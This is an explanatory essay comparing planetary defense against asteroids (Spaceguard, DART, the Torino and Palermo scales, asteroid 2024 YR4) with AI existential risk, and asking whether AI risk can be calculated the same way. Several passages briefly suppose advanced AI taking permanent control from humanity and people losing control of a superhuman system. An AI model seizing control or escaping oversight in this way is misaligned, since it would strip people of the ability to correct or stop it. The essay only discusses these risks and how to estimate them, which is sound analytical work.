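# Planetary defense, from Spaceguard to DART, compared with AI risk

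## How asteroid impacts became a public programme, and why AI is compared with them

Planetary defense means finding, tracking and, if necessary, deflecting asteroids and comets that could hit Earth. Governments have paid for it since the 1990s, with the United States spending the most. Few other public programmes guard against a global disaster that nobody has lived through, which is why people who worry about a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in how this programme came about, as are some of their critics.

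### Near-Earth objects and what they can do

A near-Earth object (NEO) is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's. Landis, Johnson and Fast, in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, count any that comes within 1.3 astronomical units of the Sun (one astronomical unit is Earth's distance from the Sun), which puts it within about 50 million km of Earth's orbit. Asteroids far outnumber comets among NEOs. According to NASA's *Planetary Defense Coordination Office* (2017), most of them came from the inner part of the main asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter, where collisions and the gravity of those two planets pushed them onto new paths. Earth collects more than 100 tons of material a day, nearly all of it sand-sized grains that burn up in the atmosphere. NASA expects an object to reach the ground only if it is at least 30 to 50 m across.

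An asteroid that never reaches the ground can still do great damage. In June 1908 an object perhaps 30 to 50 m wide exploded above the Tunguska river in Siberia and flattened at least 2,000 square km of forest. Scientists at first argued against an asteroid or comet because the explosion left no crater, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). The National Academies estimate that the same explosion over New York might have killed hundreds of thousands of people. Whether an object reaches the ground also depends on its composition. An iron-nickel object about 40 m wide did so 50,000 years ago and dug Meteor Crater in Arizona, which is 1.2 km wide. According to the Planetary Society's *When to worry about an asteroid impact*, asteroids 50 to 150 m wide can destroy a city, and they hit Earth up to once every thousand years.

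The harm from an asteroid impact becomes global at a diameter of around 1 km. The NASA workshop that studied the problem in 1991 expected impacts of this size or larger one to several times per million years. Most deaths would come from the weather rather than the blast. Dust in the stratosphere sits too high for rain to wash it out, and the cooling under it shortens the growing season for crops, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explained in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. The exact threshold for global harm is unknown, but the National Academies put possible worldwide damage above 2 to 3 km, so the 1 km line in NASA's instructions is cautious.

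An object about 10 km across struck near the Yucatán Peninsula about 65 million years ago and very likely finished off the dinosaurs, along with perhaps 30 percent of marine animal genera. Astronomers think that four asteroids this large have orbits near Earth's, and that they have found all four. Ord says it is still unclear whether such an impact would kill every human being.

### From a hypothesis to a spacecraft

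Scientists began to take asteroid impacts seriously in 1980, when Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an impact, and the dust it raised, had caused the dinosaurs' extinction. In 1990 the US House of Representatives told NASA to work out how to find more near-Earth objects (NEOs). The resulting report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (ed. Morrison, 1992), proposed an international network of telescopes, with a name borrowed from an Arthur C. Clarke novel. In July 1994 the fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90% of the NEOs at least 1 km across within ten years, a goal that also took the name Spaceguard. A 2005 law extended the search to objects of 140 m, with a deadline of 2020. In January 2016 NASA opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office. *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022) connects NASA's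 new responsibility with the growing concern around the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013. On September 26, 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) flew into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, to see how far the collision would shift its orbit.

DART was a kinetic impactor, a spacecraft that changes an asteroid's path by hitting it. The collision throws debris backwards, and the recoil adds to the push from the spacecraft's own momentum. The momentum enhancement factor, β, is the momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought, so the debris makes β greater than 1.

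Work on asteroid impacts started much more slowly than popular accounts of a steady advance suggest. In Big Think's version, public interest and scientists' advocacy led Congress to act in 1998, and Spaceguard "has been a huge success". But Fletcher Watson had published an estimate of the impact rate in 1941, based on the first three Earth-approaching asteroids ever found, and few other scientists gave it much thought for decades. Ord points out that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make impact craters at all.

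### AI risk, and who compares it with asteroids

AI risk, in this comparison, means the chance that advanced AI kills a very large number of people or permanently takes control away from humanity. People who take it seriously argue that humans control the planet's future because of their intelligence, so a system more intelligent than people could end that control. In 2020, well before the systems now in use existed, Ord roughly estimated a 50% chance that someone builds such a system this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control, for an overall risk of 10%. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study, names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, among those who have voiced this worry, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who run companies that build it.

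Doubters reply that no such AI catastrophe has ever happened and no tested theory predicts one, so a figure like Ord's is a guess. Even *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda premised on the danger being real, acknowledges that people interpret the evidence for it differently.

Ord uses asteroids as the model of a danger that people dealt with properly. In *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risks (those that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its prospects), Ord wrote that "no other existential risk is as well handled". This judgment is mostly about the search, in which astronomers have looked and found nothing on its way. No proposed deflection method would work on an object big enough to cause human extinction. Ord also thinks the very largest comets are about as likely to hit Earth as asteroids of the same size, and comets are harder to spot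 and deflect.

When asked whether other existential risks might follow the same path, Ord was "not that optimistic", because the asteroid scientists "got a bit lucky" with the comet at Jupiter and with two films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. This is in tension with his overall estimate of existential risk this century, one in six, which already assumes some luck of this kind. He puts the risk at one in three if people carry on much as they are. He reaches the lower figure by supposing that people will respond to arguments and, as AI and engineered pandemics become more dangerous, to near misses and unmistakable warning signs.

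Carl Shulman, a former research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes a case for reducing existential risk that doesn't depend on philosophy about future generations. In the 2021 interview *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, he starts from the fact that US agencies will spend up to $4 million to save one American life, which makes saving all Americans worth about $1,300 trillion. If the risk is one in six, as Ord estimates, the government should be willing to pay about $2.2 trillion for a programme that cuts that risk by 1%. According to the interview's summary, similar reasoning helped NASA get funding to scan the sky, and its public advocates included Richard Posner, Larry Summers and Cass Sunstein. In the later paper *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit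 analysis is enough to justify much more spending against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

The same calculation gives a modest figure for asteroids. Shulman told 80,000 Hours to expect an impact on the dinosaur-killing scale in about one century out of a million. If the loss is valued at $1,300 trillion, removing that risk is worth $1.3 billion a century, or $13 million a year. Smaller impacts and the lives of non-Americans would raise the figure, which happens to fall within the $10 million to $15 million a year that the 1992 plan set aside for running its telescopes. For a long time Congress paid less than that. NASA was still spending less than $4 million a year on the search in 2009, according to The Space Review's (2022) review of NASA's official history. By 2014 the budget had risen tenfold, to $40 million, because the Obama administration had dropped the Constellation programme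 and wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, so it needed to find suitable ones. The cost-benefit argument may well have helped to start the search, but it does not explain most of the funding.

Shulman does not think the argument alone will be enough to prompt action on AI either. Voters forget rare disasters, so spending on flood defenses jumps after a flood and then dwindles, although the yearly chance of a flood has not changed. Voters also struggle to judge how large an unfamiliar risk is and which responses to it are self-serving, so politicians have little reason to get these judgments right. He expects both problems to be worse for threats that nobody has faced before.

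Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of the asteroid search to test whether spending now can predictably improve the distant future. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that asteroid impacts are an exception among existential risks because they involve a purely physical system, and that the methods used to estimate their risk do not carry over to AI.

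### Four conditions

Astronomers could calculate the probability of an impact, searching for asteroids cost little, no industry made money from them, and in 1994 people around the world watched a comet hit Jupiter. The comparison with AI rests mostly on these four conditions, and each needs checking for asteroids as well as for AI.

For an asteroid that telescopes have already detected, astronomers compute an impact probability, which is the share of its possible orbits, weighted by how well each fits the observations, that hit Earth on a given date. The Torino scale, meant for the public, runs from 0 to 10 and combines this probability with the energy of the impact. The Palermo scale is logarithmic and compares the threat from one object with the background risk from all objects of that energy or more. UNDRR's *Near-Earth Object*, a hazard description from the UN's disaster-risk office,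 gives the agreed threshold for issuing a warning as a 1% chance of impact, and the threshold for starting preparations on the ground as 10%. The residual risk, from objects nobody has found yet, depends on much less certain estimates of how many there are and how much damage each would do.

A comparable estimate for AI would need a reference class, which is a set of past events used to estimate the probability of a new one, or a tested model in its place. Car insurers, for example, have records of millions of accidents. Without a reference class or a tested model, an estimate is a subjective probability, which rests on a person's judgment, as Ord's 10% does.

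Searching for asteroids well would have cost a rich country very little, and the United States spent less than that. Nobody built the six new telescopes that the 1992 report had called for, and NASA instead refitted old ones that had little other use. Astronomers measure progress by completeness, the share of the estimated number of objects above a given size that they have found. For objects of 1 km and more, Landis and colleagues date the 90% mark to the end of 2010, about two years late. In 2007 NASA told Congress that it had neither the funding nor the resources to meet the 140 m goal, as Scientific American's *When the Sky Falls, Where Will NASA Be* reported at the time. The 2020 deadline passed with the work unfinished. In 2023 Landis and colleagues thought finishing it could take up to a decade after the launch of NEO Surveyor, a new space telescope then due in 2027. The closest thing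 AI has to a telescope survey is the evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do.

AI companies make money from the systems that are supposed to be dangerous, while nobody sells asteroids. Even so, people can gain from a defense when nobody gains from the threat. In 1990 the House asked NASA for ways to destroy or divert asteroids as well as find them. It was acting on recommendations from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a society of the engineers who would design any such defense.

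Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 is the standard example of a triggering event, a visible event that moves the public or officials to act on a risk that specialists already know about. Such an event is supposed to lead to mobilization, the commitment of public money, law and institutions to reducing the risk. Landis and colleagues credit the comet with "significant impetus", though the House had made its request to NASA almost four years before the first fragment hit.

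## How the risk of an asteroid impact is calculated

Asteroid specialists use "risk" for two different numbers. One is the number of people that impacts of all sizes would kill per year, averaged over millions of years. The other is the chance that a particular known object will hit Earth on a particular day. People who compare asteroids with AI often say that astronomers can calculate the probability of an impact, which is true for single objects. The average death toll is a much rougher estimate, because it depends partly on guesses about how a dust-filled sky would affect farming and society.

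### The average death toll

Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist, and David Morrison, the NASA astronomer who edited the 1992 Spaceguard report, published the best-known estimate of the average risk in *Nature* in 1994. They explained the calculation at length in *The Impact Hazard* (1993), written with Paul Slovic, who studies how people perceive risk. The calculation depends on how often impacts of each energy happen, the energy above which an impact becomes a global catastrophe, and the number of deaths an impact would cause.

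The curve gives the rate of impacts by energy, in megatons of TNT, rather than by the width of the object. An asteroid typically hits Earth at about 20 km per second, and at that speed a rock carries roughly 50 times the energy of its own weight in TNT. The rate is estimated from craters on the Moon. They have been accumulating on its dark lava plains for about 3 billion years, so dividing the number of craters on a given area by the age of the plain gives an average rate for this part of the solar system. The geologist Eugene Shoemaker published the resulting curve for Earth in 1983. Telescopes could not have supplied it, because even by the end of 1992 astronomers had catalogued only 163 asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, and the catalogue was less than 10% complete for objects 1 km across. Above 100 m, though, the available telescope counts agreed well with the craters.

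On this curve, an object with the energy of the Hiroshima bomb arrives about once a year. Such objects do no harm, because objects carrying less than about 10 megatons usually break up high in the atmosphere. An explosion like the one over Tunguska in 1908, which Morrison and colleagues put at 10 to 20 megatons, happens every few centuries.

Morrison and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity, mostly through famine. To do that, it would have to raise enough dust to cool the surface by a few degrees for many months. Brian Toon and colleagues had modelled how large an impact that would take. At 100,000 megatons, the effect on the climate is probably like that of a big volcanic eruption, such as Tambora in 1815, with crop losses across at least one region. At a million megatons, less than 1% of sunlight gets through, and crops fail on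 a large scale. Toon's group called the range in between a grey area. Morrison's group chose 500,000 megatons as the threshold, near the upper end of that range, which corresponds to a stony asteroid a little over 1.5 km wide. On Shoemaker's curve, impacts of at least that energy happen about once every 500,000 years.

The number of deaths, 1.5 billion out of the roughly 5 billion people then alive, does not come from a model of famine. It follows from the definition of a catastrophe. Morrison and colleagues argued that few countries store a year's worth of food and that a lost harvest might bring down economies and governments, but they acknowledged that it is very difficult to estimate how well societies would hold up. Deaths from the blast were easier. They started from the forest flattened at Tunguska, assumed that many buildings would fall over a similar area, scaled the area up with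 energy, and multiplied by the average number of people per hectare of land. The result is

deaths = 2,000 × Y^(2/3)

where Y is the energy in megatons. For a million megatons that comes to 20 million. Near the threshold, then, the blast accounts for little more than 1% of the toll, and the assumption about famine accounts for the rest.

If an impact kills 1.5 billion people once every 500,000 years, the average is 3,000 deaths a year. In a population of 5 billion, each person's risk is about 1 in 1.7 million per year, or about 1 in 2 million in the chapter's round figures. Over a 70-year life, the risk is about 1 in 24,000. Impacts in the deep ocean that are too small to upset the climate could still raise tsunamis, which Morrison and colleagues thought might kill some hundreds of people a year on average. Adding 500 deaths a year raises the lifetime risk to about 1 in 20,000, the figure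 they gave.

The average of 3,000 deaths a year from impacts reflects a very rare event that would kill enough people to outweigh all the years with no deaths. The actual toll in almost every year is zero. The chapter lists earthquakes, cyclones and floods that killed hundreds of thousands of people or more, while impacts killed nobody over the same period.

Most of the average annual deaths come from impacts in a narrow range of sizes. Explosions like Tunguska contribute tens of deaths a year. An impact like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs might kill everyone, but it happens only about once in 100 million years, so it adds only 50 deaths a year. The risk peaks just above the threshold, where the death toll jumps from tens of millions to 1.5 billion while the frequency hardly changes. This gave the Spaceguard planners a good reason to look first for objects about 1 km across or larger,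 even if the estimate of 3,000 deaths a year is far off.

### How firm the average is

Morrison and colleagues thought the true threshold for catastrophe might lie between 50,000 and 5 million megatons, a tenth to ten times the value they used. For a stony asteroid, that means a width between just under 1 km and just under 4 km. Impact frequency falls roughly with the 0.8 power of energy, so a threshold ten times lower would make catastrophes about six times as common. The team put the lifetime risk between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 100,000.

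Much smaller changes than that can alter how the risk compares with everyday dangers. The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)*, by the MIT planetary scientist Richard Binzel, reprints a table of lifetime odds for Americans and credits it to Chapman and Morrison's 1994 article. The table puts death by asteroid or comet at 1 in 40,000, between death in a flood (1 in 30,000) and death in a tornado (1 in 60,000). The 1993 chapter's figure of 1 in 20,000 would move impacts above floods, as the chapter itself claims, and level with passenger aircraft crashes. Binzel's worked example shows how a factor of two can arise. He assumes one global impact every million years instead of two, with a quarter of the world's people killed, which gives each person a 1 in 4 million chance of dying this way each year, or 1 in 40,000 over a century. Nobody in the early 1990s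 had good enough evidence to choose between one impact and two per million years, so the ranking against floods and plane crashes means very little.

Later estimates were mostly lower. Chapman (2004), in *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*, cut the average from about 3,000 deaths a year to about 1,000, using work by a NASA team that reported in 2003. By then, astronomers had found enough asteroids to see that fewer were larger than 1 km than they had thought, and the estimated size needed for global effects had gone up. The new range was 363 to 3,209 deaths a year, which put the old central figure close to the maximum. Chapman also lowered the estimated tsunami toll to a tenth of the people in the flooded zones, because warnings and evacuation had saved about nine in ten in past tsunamis. The estimated risk from comets fell too. The 1993 chapter had allowed for comets to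 hit up to a quarter as often as asteroids of the same energy, while Chapman put them at about 1% of the total risk.

The estimates rose and then fell. In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Morrison (2002) put the risk from objects over 1 km at about 1 in a million per person per year, twice the 1993 figure. Chapman's 1,000 deaths a year, spread over the 6.4 billion people alive in 2004, come to about 1 in 6 million. The two figures, published within about a year and a half of each other, differed by a factor of six, although the two men had worked on the problem together for more than a decade.

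Chapman regarded the frequency of impacts as fairly well known, their physical effects as less well understood, and their effects on society as the least understood. Military satellites record small explosions in the upper atmosphere, and telescopes find large asteroids, but objects between about 10 and 200 m wide are too rare for the satellites and too faint to discover easily. Their frequency was uncertain by almost a factor of ten. Chapman thought that a 15-megaton explosion should happen less than once in a thousand years, so it was odd that one had happened at Tunguska as recently as 1908. He suggested that the Tunguska object may have been smaller and more ordinary than people had assumed.

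### The chance that one asteroid hits

The uncertainty about famine and craters does not affect the calculation of an asteroid's orbit. A new asteroid appears to a telescope as a point of light that moves against the stars. Observers measure its position at several times and send the measurements to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects them from all over the world. Three groups then calculate the orbit separately: NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies in California, a European Space Agency (ESA) centre in Italy, and NEODyS, also in Italy.

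Every measured position is slightly wrong, so many different orbits fit the observations, some better than others. In the most direct version of the calculation, a computer draws a large random sample of these orbits, with better-fitting ones more likely to be chosen, and runs each one forward to the date in question. The share that hit Earth is the impact probability. Plotted for a single day, the asteroid's possible positions form a long, thin trail, because a tiny error in the estimated orbital period puts the predicted position further ahead or behind with every orbit.

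More observations shorten the trail, which often raises the probability of impact at first. Suppose that the trail is 1 million km long, that Earth, which is about 12,700 km wide, lies somewhere on it, and that every point is equally likely. Ignoring Earth's gravity, the chance of a hit is 1.3%. A few more nights of observation shorten the trail to 400,000 km. If Earth is still on it, the chance is now 3.2%, although the asteroid's path has not changed. If further observations shorten the trail to 100,000 km, either Earth is still on it and the chance is almost 13%, or Earth is no longer on it and the chance is practically zero. Most asteroids miss, so the probability usually climbs slowly and then drops suddenly. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) calls this pattern well understood. For an asteroid that was going to hit, the probability would climb in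 the same way at first but continue to 100%.

If the calculation is sound, about one in every hundred asteroids that reach a 1% probability of impact will hit. *2024YR4* (2025), a set of slides from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), uses this to estimate how often such warnings should occur for asteroids around 60 m wide. One of these hits Earth about every 5,000 years, and there should be a hundred 1% warnings for every impact, so a warning should come about once every 50 years.

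Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) warned in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* that calculated impact probabilities could be off by a factor of ten or more, though the error is generally much smaller. The main difficulty is that the probabilities depend on how accurate the observations are, which astronomers also have to estimate.

### The Torino and Palermo scales

The Torino and Palermo scales combine the probability of an impact with its energy, because the same probability calls for different responses depending on the size of the object. Binzel created the Torino scale for the public, and a working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999 at a meeting in Turin. Binzel's paper *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* recommends always giving the number together with the date of the close approach. A 0 means that there is practically no chance of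 a collision or that the object is too small to matter. According to Rayl (2005), a 10 means that a global catastrophe is certain. A 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction, and it merits attention from the public and officials if the close approach is less than ten years away.

The scale did not calm people as Binzel had hoped. According to Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*, warnings of very unlikely impacts frightened the public. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's near-Earth object group, complained that people saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next. In 2005 astronomers reworded the scale to make clear that more observations will usually bring the estimated risk down to zero.

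Specialists needed something finer. On the Torino scale an impact 90 days away gets the same number as one 90 years away, and two nearly identical cases can fall on either side of a boundary. Most objects with any chance of hitting Earth score 0, so the scale gives no help in deciding which of them to observe next. Chesley and colleagues therefore proposed the Palermo scale, which they named after the observatory where an astronomer discovered the first asteroid. Its formula is

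PS = log10(P / (f × T)), with f = 0.03 × E^(−4/5)

P is the impact probability, E is the energy of the impact in megatons, and T is the number of years until it would happen. The background frequency, f, is the chance in any one year that some object hits Earth with an energy of E or more. Multiplying f by T gives roughly the chance of such an impact between now and then. The logarithm turns each factor of ten into one step on the scale. A value of 0 means that the asteroid is as threatening as the background, +2 means a hundred times as threatening, and −2 means a hundredth as threatening. *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, NASA's guide for users, recommends careful monitoring between −2 and 0 and some concern above 0.

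A long wait before a possible impact greatly lowers its score. Chesley and colleagues applied the formula to Eros, a huge asteroid that might have a one-in-a-million chance of hitting Earth about a million years from now. The impact would release far more energy than any civilization could survive, but it scores only −3.9. The formula puts the chance that some object hits Earth with at least that much energy during those million years at about 1 in 120, roughly 8,000 times the chance that Eros does.

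Both calculations use the impact frequency f. Chesley and colleagues took it from the frequency curve that Chapman and Morrison had used, so the rating of any single asteroid depends on the old counts of lunar craters. They deliberately did not adjust f for the progress of the search, because the residual risk falls as the catalogue grows and they wanted a fixed standard of comparison.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

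On December 27, 2024, an ATLAS survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, which had passed Earth two days earlier at about twice the distance of the Moon. It orbits the Sun almost exactly once every four years, so it would return in December 2028 and 2032. NASA, ESA and NEODyS each calculated a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit Earth on December 22, 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025) is the fullest account of what followed. Todd Borzych, a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship at NASA, interviewed 36 of the people involved.

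The asteroid's size had to come from its brightness. Chesley and colleagues give the standard formula:

D = 1,329 km × 10^(−H/5) / √p

D is the diameter, H is the absolute magnitude (a measure of how bright the object would look at a standard distance, with lower numbers for brighter objects), and p is the share of sunlight that the surface reflects. For 2024 YR4, H was about 24. With the standard value of 0.154 for p, the diameter comes to 54 m. At the standard density, the mass is about 210,000 tonnes, and at the expected impact speed of 17 km per second, the energy is a little over 7 megatons. Gizmodo reported NASA's figure as about 8. The surface could have reflected much more or less light than the standard value, so astronomers allowed for a diameter anywhere from 40 to 90 m. A 90 m asteroid carries about eleven times as much energy as a 40 m one. NASA expected an asteroid at the smaller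 end of this range to break windows and do minor structural damage across a city, and one at the top of the range to bring down houses.

In mid-January, Davide Farnocchia of NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies simulated the observations still to come and found a 70% chance that the impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 would rise above 1%. It passed 1% on January 27. The asteroid went from 1 to 3 on the Torino scale, and the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first real warning. In mid-February a full moon made the sky too bright for observations. When they resumed, two position measurements, one from the Canary Islands and one from New Mexico, raised NASA's figure to 3.1% on February 18. According to *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), that was the highest impact probability NASA had ever recorded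 for an object of this size or larger.

The Palermo value at the peak follows from the formula. With E = 8, the background frequency is 0.03 × 8^(−4/5), or 0.0057 a year, which is one impact every 176 years. From February 18, 2025 to December 22, 2032 is 7.84 years, so f × T is 0.045. Dividing 0.031 by 0.045 gives 0.70, and the logarithm of that is −0.16. Even at its peak, then, 2024 YR4 scored slightly below the background. The same calculation for the other dates, with NASA's probabilities and 8 megatons throughout, gives these values:

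| Date | Impact probability | Palermo value |
|---|---|---|
| December 27, 2024 | 0.05% | −2.0 |
| January 27, 2025 | 1.2% | −0.6 |
| February 18, 2025 | 3.1% | −0.2 |
| February 19, 2025 | 1.5% | −0.5 |
| February 20, 2025 | 0.28% | −1.2 |
| February 24, 2025 | 0.004% (1 in 26,000) | −3.1 |

The negative score at the peak is misleading because the formula uses an outdated background frequency for small asteroids. It implies an impact of 8 megatons or more every 176 years, while the warning network's slides give an interval of about 5,000 years for asteroids of this size. With the 5,000-year interval, the peak score becomes +1.3, or about twenty times the background risk. Keeping the formula fixed lets astronomers compare this year's asteroids with those of 2002, but here it made a very unusual case look almost routine.

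Farnocchia's group, ESA's centre and NEODyS calculated different probabilities. On the day of the peak, ESA's estimate was 2.8% and NEODyS's was 2.3%. In January, ESA's had been 0.99% when NASA's was 0.5%. The groups deliberately used different methods, and they weighted the data differently. The analysts excluded measurements that some observatories had made against outdated star catalogues, and gave less weight to data from observatories that had sent no estimate of their errors. An impact probability therefore involves some judgment, but the analysts were choosing between measurements that anyone could repeat on the next clear night. A few nights later the three groups agreed.

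Lance Benner, a radar specialist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told Borzych that radar images from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico would probably have taken the asteroid off the risk list early on, but Arecibo had collapsed in 2020. Astronomers also searched old photographs for the asteroid, since one reliable position from years earlier could have shown whether it would hit Earth, but the earliest usable image they found was taken only two days before the discovery. By April or May 2025 the asteroid would be too faint for ground-based telescopes, and it would not come back into view until 2028. If the observations had gone less well, governments might have faced an impact probability above 1% for three years.

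The chance of a lunar impact then rose and fell in the same way, on a smaller scale. As the trail of possible positions moved off Earth, more of it fell across the Moon, and the chance of a lunar impact rose from 0.8% on February 19 to 1.7% five days later. In March the James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid's heat, which gave a width of 60 m, give or take 7 m. Webb's last measurement of its position that year, in May, raised the chance of a lunar impact to 4.3%, where it stayed for the rest of the year. Webb found the asteroid again in February 2026, and according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*, the new positions reduced the chance to zero.

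### "Not statistical"

Morrison told the House subcommittee in 2002 that "the actual risk is not statistical". Any asteroid that will hit Earth this century is already on its way. Asteroids "do not alter their orbits capriciously", he said, and one that could hit Earth will usually pass close by many times first, which gives telescopes many chances to find it. Astronomers can then predict its path for decades. The asteroid 2024 YR4 was always going to miss Earth, and its path did not change between February 18 and February 24, 2025. The estimated 3.1% chance of impact reflected astronomers' uncertainty about that path.

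A comet from the outer solar system might give only a few months' warning, and telescopes will miss many asteroids 30 or 40 m across until they explode. Astronomers also lose track of some objects before they can calculate their orbits precisely. In January 2002, 13 asteroids that nobody was observing still had some chance of hitting Earth, and Chesley and colleagues counted nine of them as lost. The estimated impact probability for a lost asteroid stays the same until someone finds it again.

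For a large asteroid, though, Morrison's argument is strong. The average, whether 3,000 deaths a year or 1,000, is then useful for deciding whether a search is worth paying for. It does not have to be accurate, and Morrison told Congress that policy did not need precise estimates of the frequency or consequences of impacts. The telescopes could find a large asteroid on course to hit Earth, or show that there was none.

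## Whether the risk from AI can be calculated in the same way

Astronomers can measure an asteroid's path, but nobody can measure where a future AI system is heading, so any probability of an AI catastrophe has to come from past events, a theory or somebody's judgment. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined all three sources in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and concluded that none gives a number that a government could justify to the public. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they worry that a figure like 10% sounds as if a method produced it, and that officials might restrict people's freedom because of it.

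### Frequencies and theories

Past events predict a new one better when similar processes cause them. This works well enough for car insurance, where Narayanan and Kapoor guess that a driver's estimated risk might change by 20% depending on which other drivers the insurer uses for comparison. In politics the choice of comparison is harder. For example, when Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared its exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps, because the big unknowns are whether anyone will build a system far more intelligent than people and whether people could keep control of it.

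Estimates of AI risk based on past extinction rates depend heavily on the choice of reference class. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects rates from several classes and applies them to the fifty years after someone builds a superhuman AI. The weighted average is 6.7% for species that met a new and much cleverer one, mostly animals that met humans. It is 0.005% for proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids, supernovae and bioweapons. For past inventions that looked threatening it is 3.9%, but that figure comes largely from the starting assumption, since no invention has killed everyone. Estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 from these classes range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff takes this as a case for concern that doesn't rest on speculation, which seems fair. But the top of the range is more than a thousand times the bottom,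 and choosing between the animal and asteroid classes is a matter of judgment.

Deducing a probability requires a model that both sides accept, and among existential risks Narayanan and Kapoor think only asteroid impact has one. Data from nuclear weapons tests, for example, help scientists work out how much dust would darken the sky. The model settles less than the essay suggests, because the death toll still depends on an assumption about famine. Even so, the frequency of impacts puts an upper limit on the risk, and AI risk has no such limit. If an impact large enough for a global catastrophe happens once in 500,000 years, it can't kill people more often than that, however badly they would cope.

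The nearest thing to a theory for AI starts from the human brain. Several researchers have assumed that a machine as capable as a person would need about as many calculations as a brain performs, then estimated that number. Both steps are much less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation. Even if they were right, they would help to predict when someone could build the machine, but not whether people would lose control of it.

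A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact as if nobody will try to prevent it. They should do so, because a figure that assumed a successful deflection would make the deflection look unnecessary. The risk from AI can't be calculated without considering human action, because people build the systems. To leave out only the safety work, forecasters have to imagine companies making AI more capable without making it more controllable, but companies work on both because customers want a product that does what they ask. Two people may therefore give different probabilities if they have imagined different amounts of safety work.

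### Why a track record does not help

Forecasters who have neither a frequency nor a theory to work from can still ask to be trusted because of their past successes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting something completely different. They also argue on mathematical grounds that, even if the skill does carry over, a forecaster can hugely overestimate the probability of rare events without this ever showing in their track record.

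Suppose two forecasters, F and G, each predict a large number of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, except that it gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so its forecast for a one-in-a-million event is 10,000 times too high. F is the better forecaster, which people would usually find out by scoring every forecast against what happened. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

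Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and F and G both forecast the other ninety-nine correctly. G loses very little by forecasting 1% for the rare events, because they almost never happen and a forecast of 1% is then nearly as good as a forecast of zero. Averaged over all events, G scores about 0.000025 points per forecast worse than F, while luck typically moves a single score by about 0.3. The effect of luck on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing F ahead. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion.

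Those totals assume that F and G predict different events. If they answer the same questions, as people in a tournament do, most of the luck affects both equally, and the same kind of calculation gives around 100,000 questions under either rule. That is far fewer, but no tournament comes close to asking that many.

Underestimates are much easier to catch than overestimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a figure near the top of the plausible range. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect selection bias, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might guess too low, but leave them out because they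 think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict AI.

### What people have estimated

The most elaborate attempt to get good estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. They spent months discussing the risks in teams, with prizes for good arguments. Because the answers couldn't be checked until 2100, the organizers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

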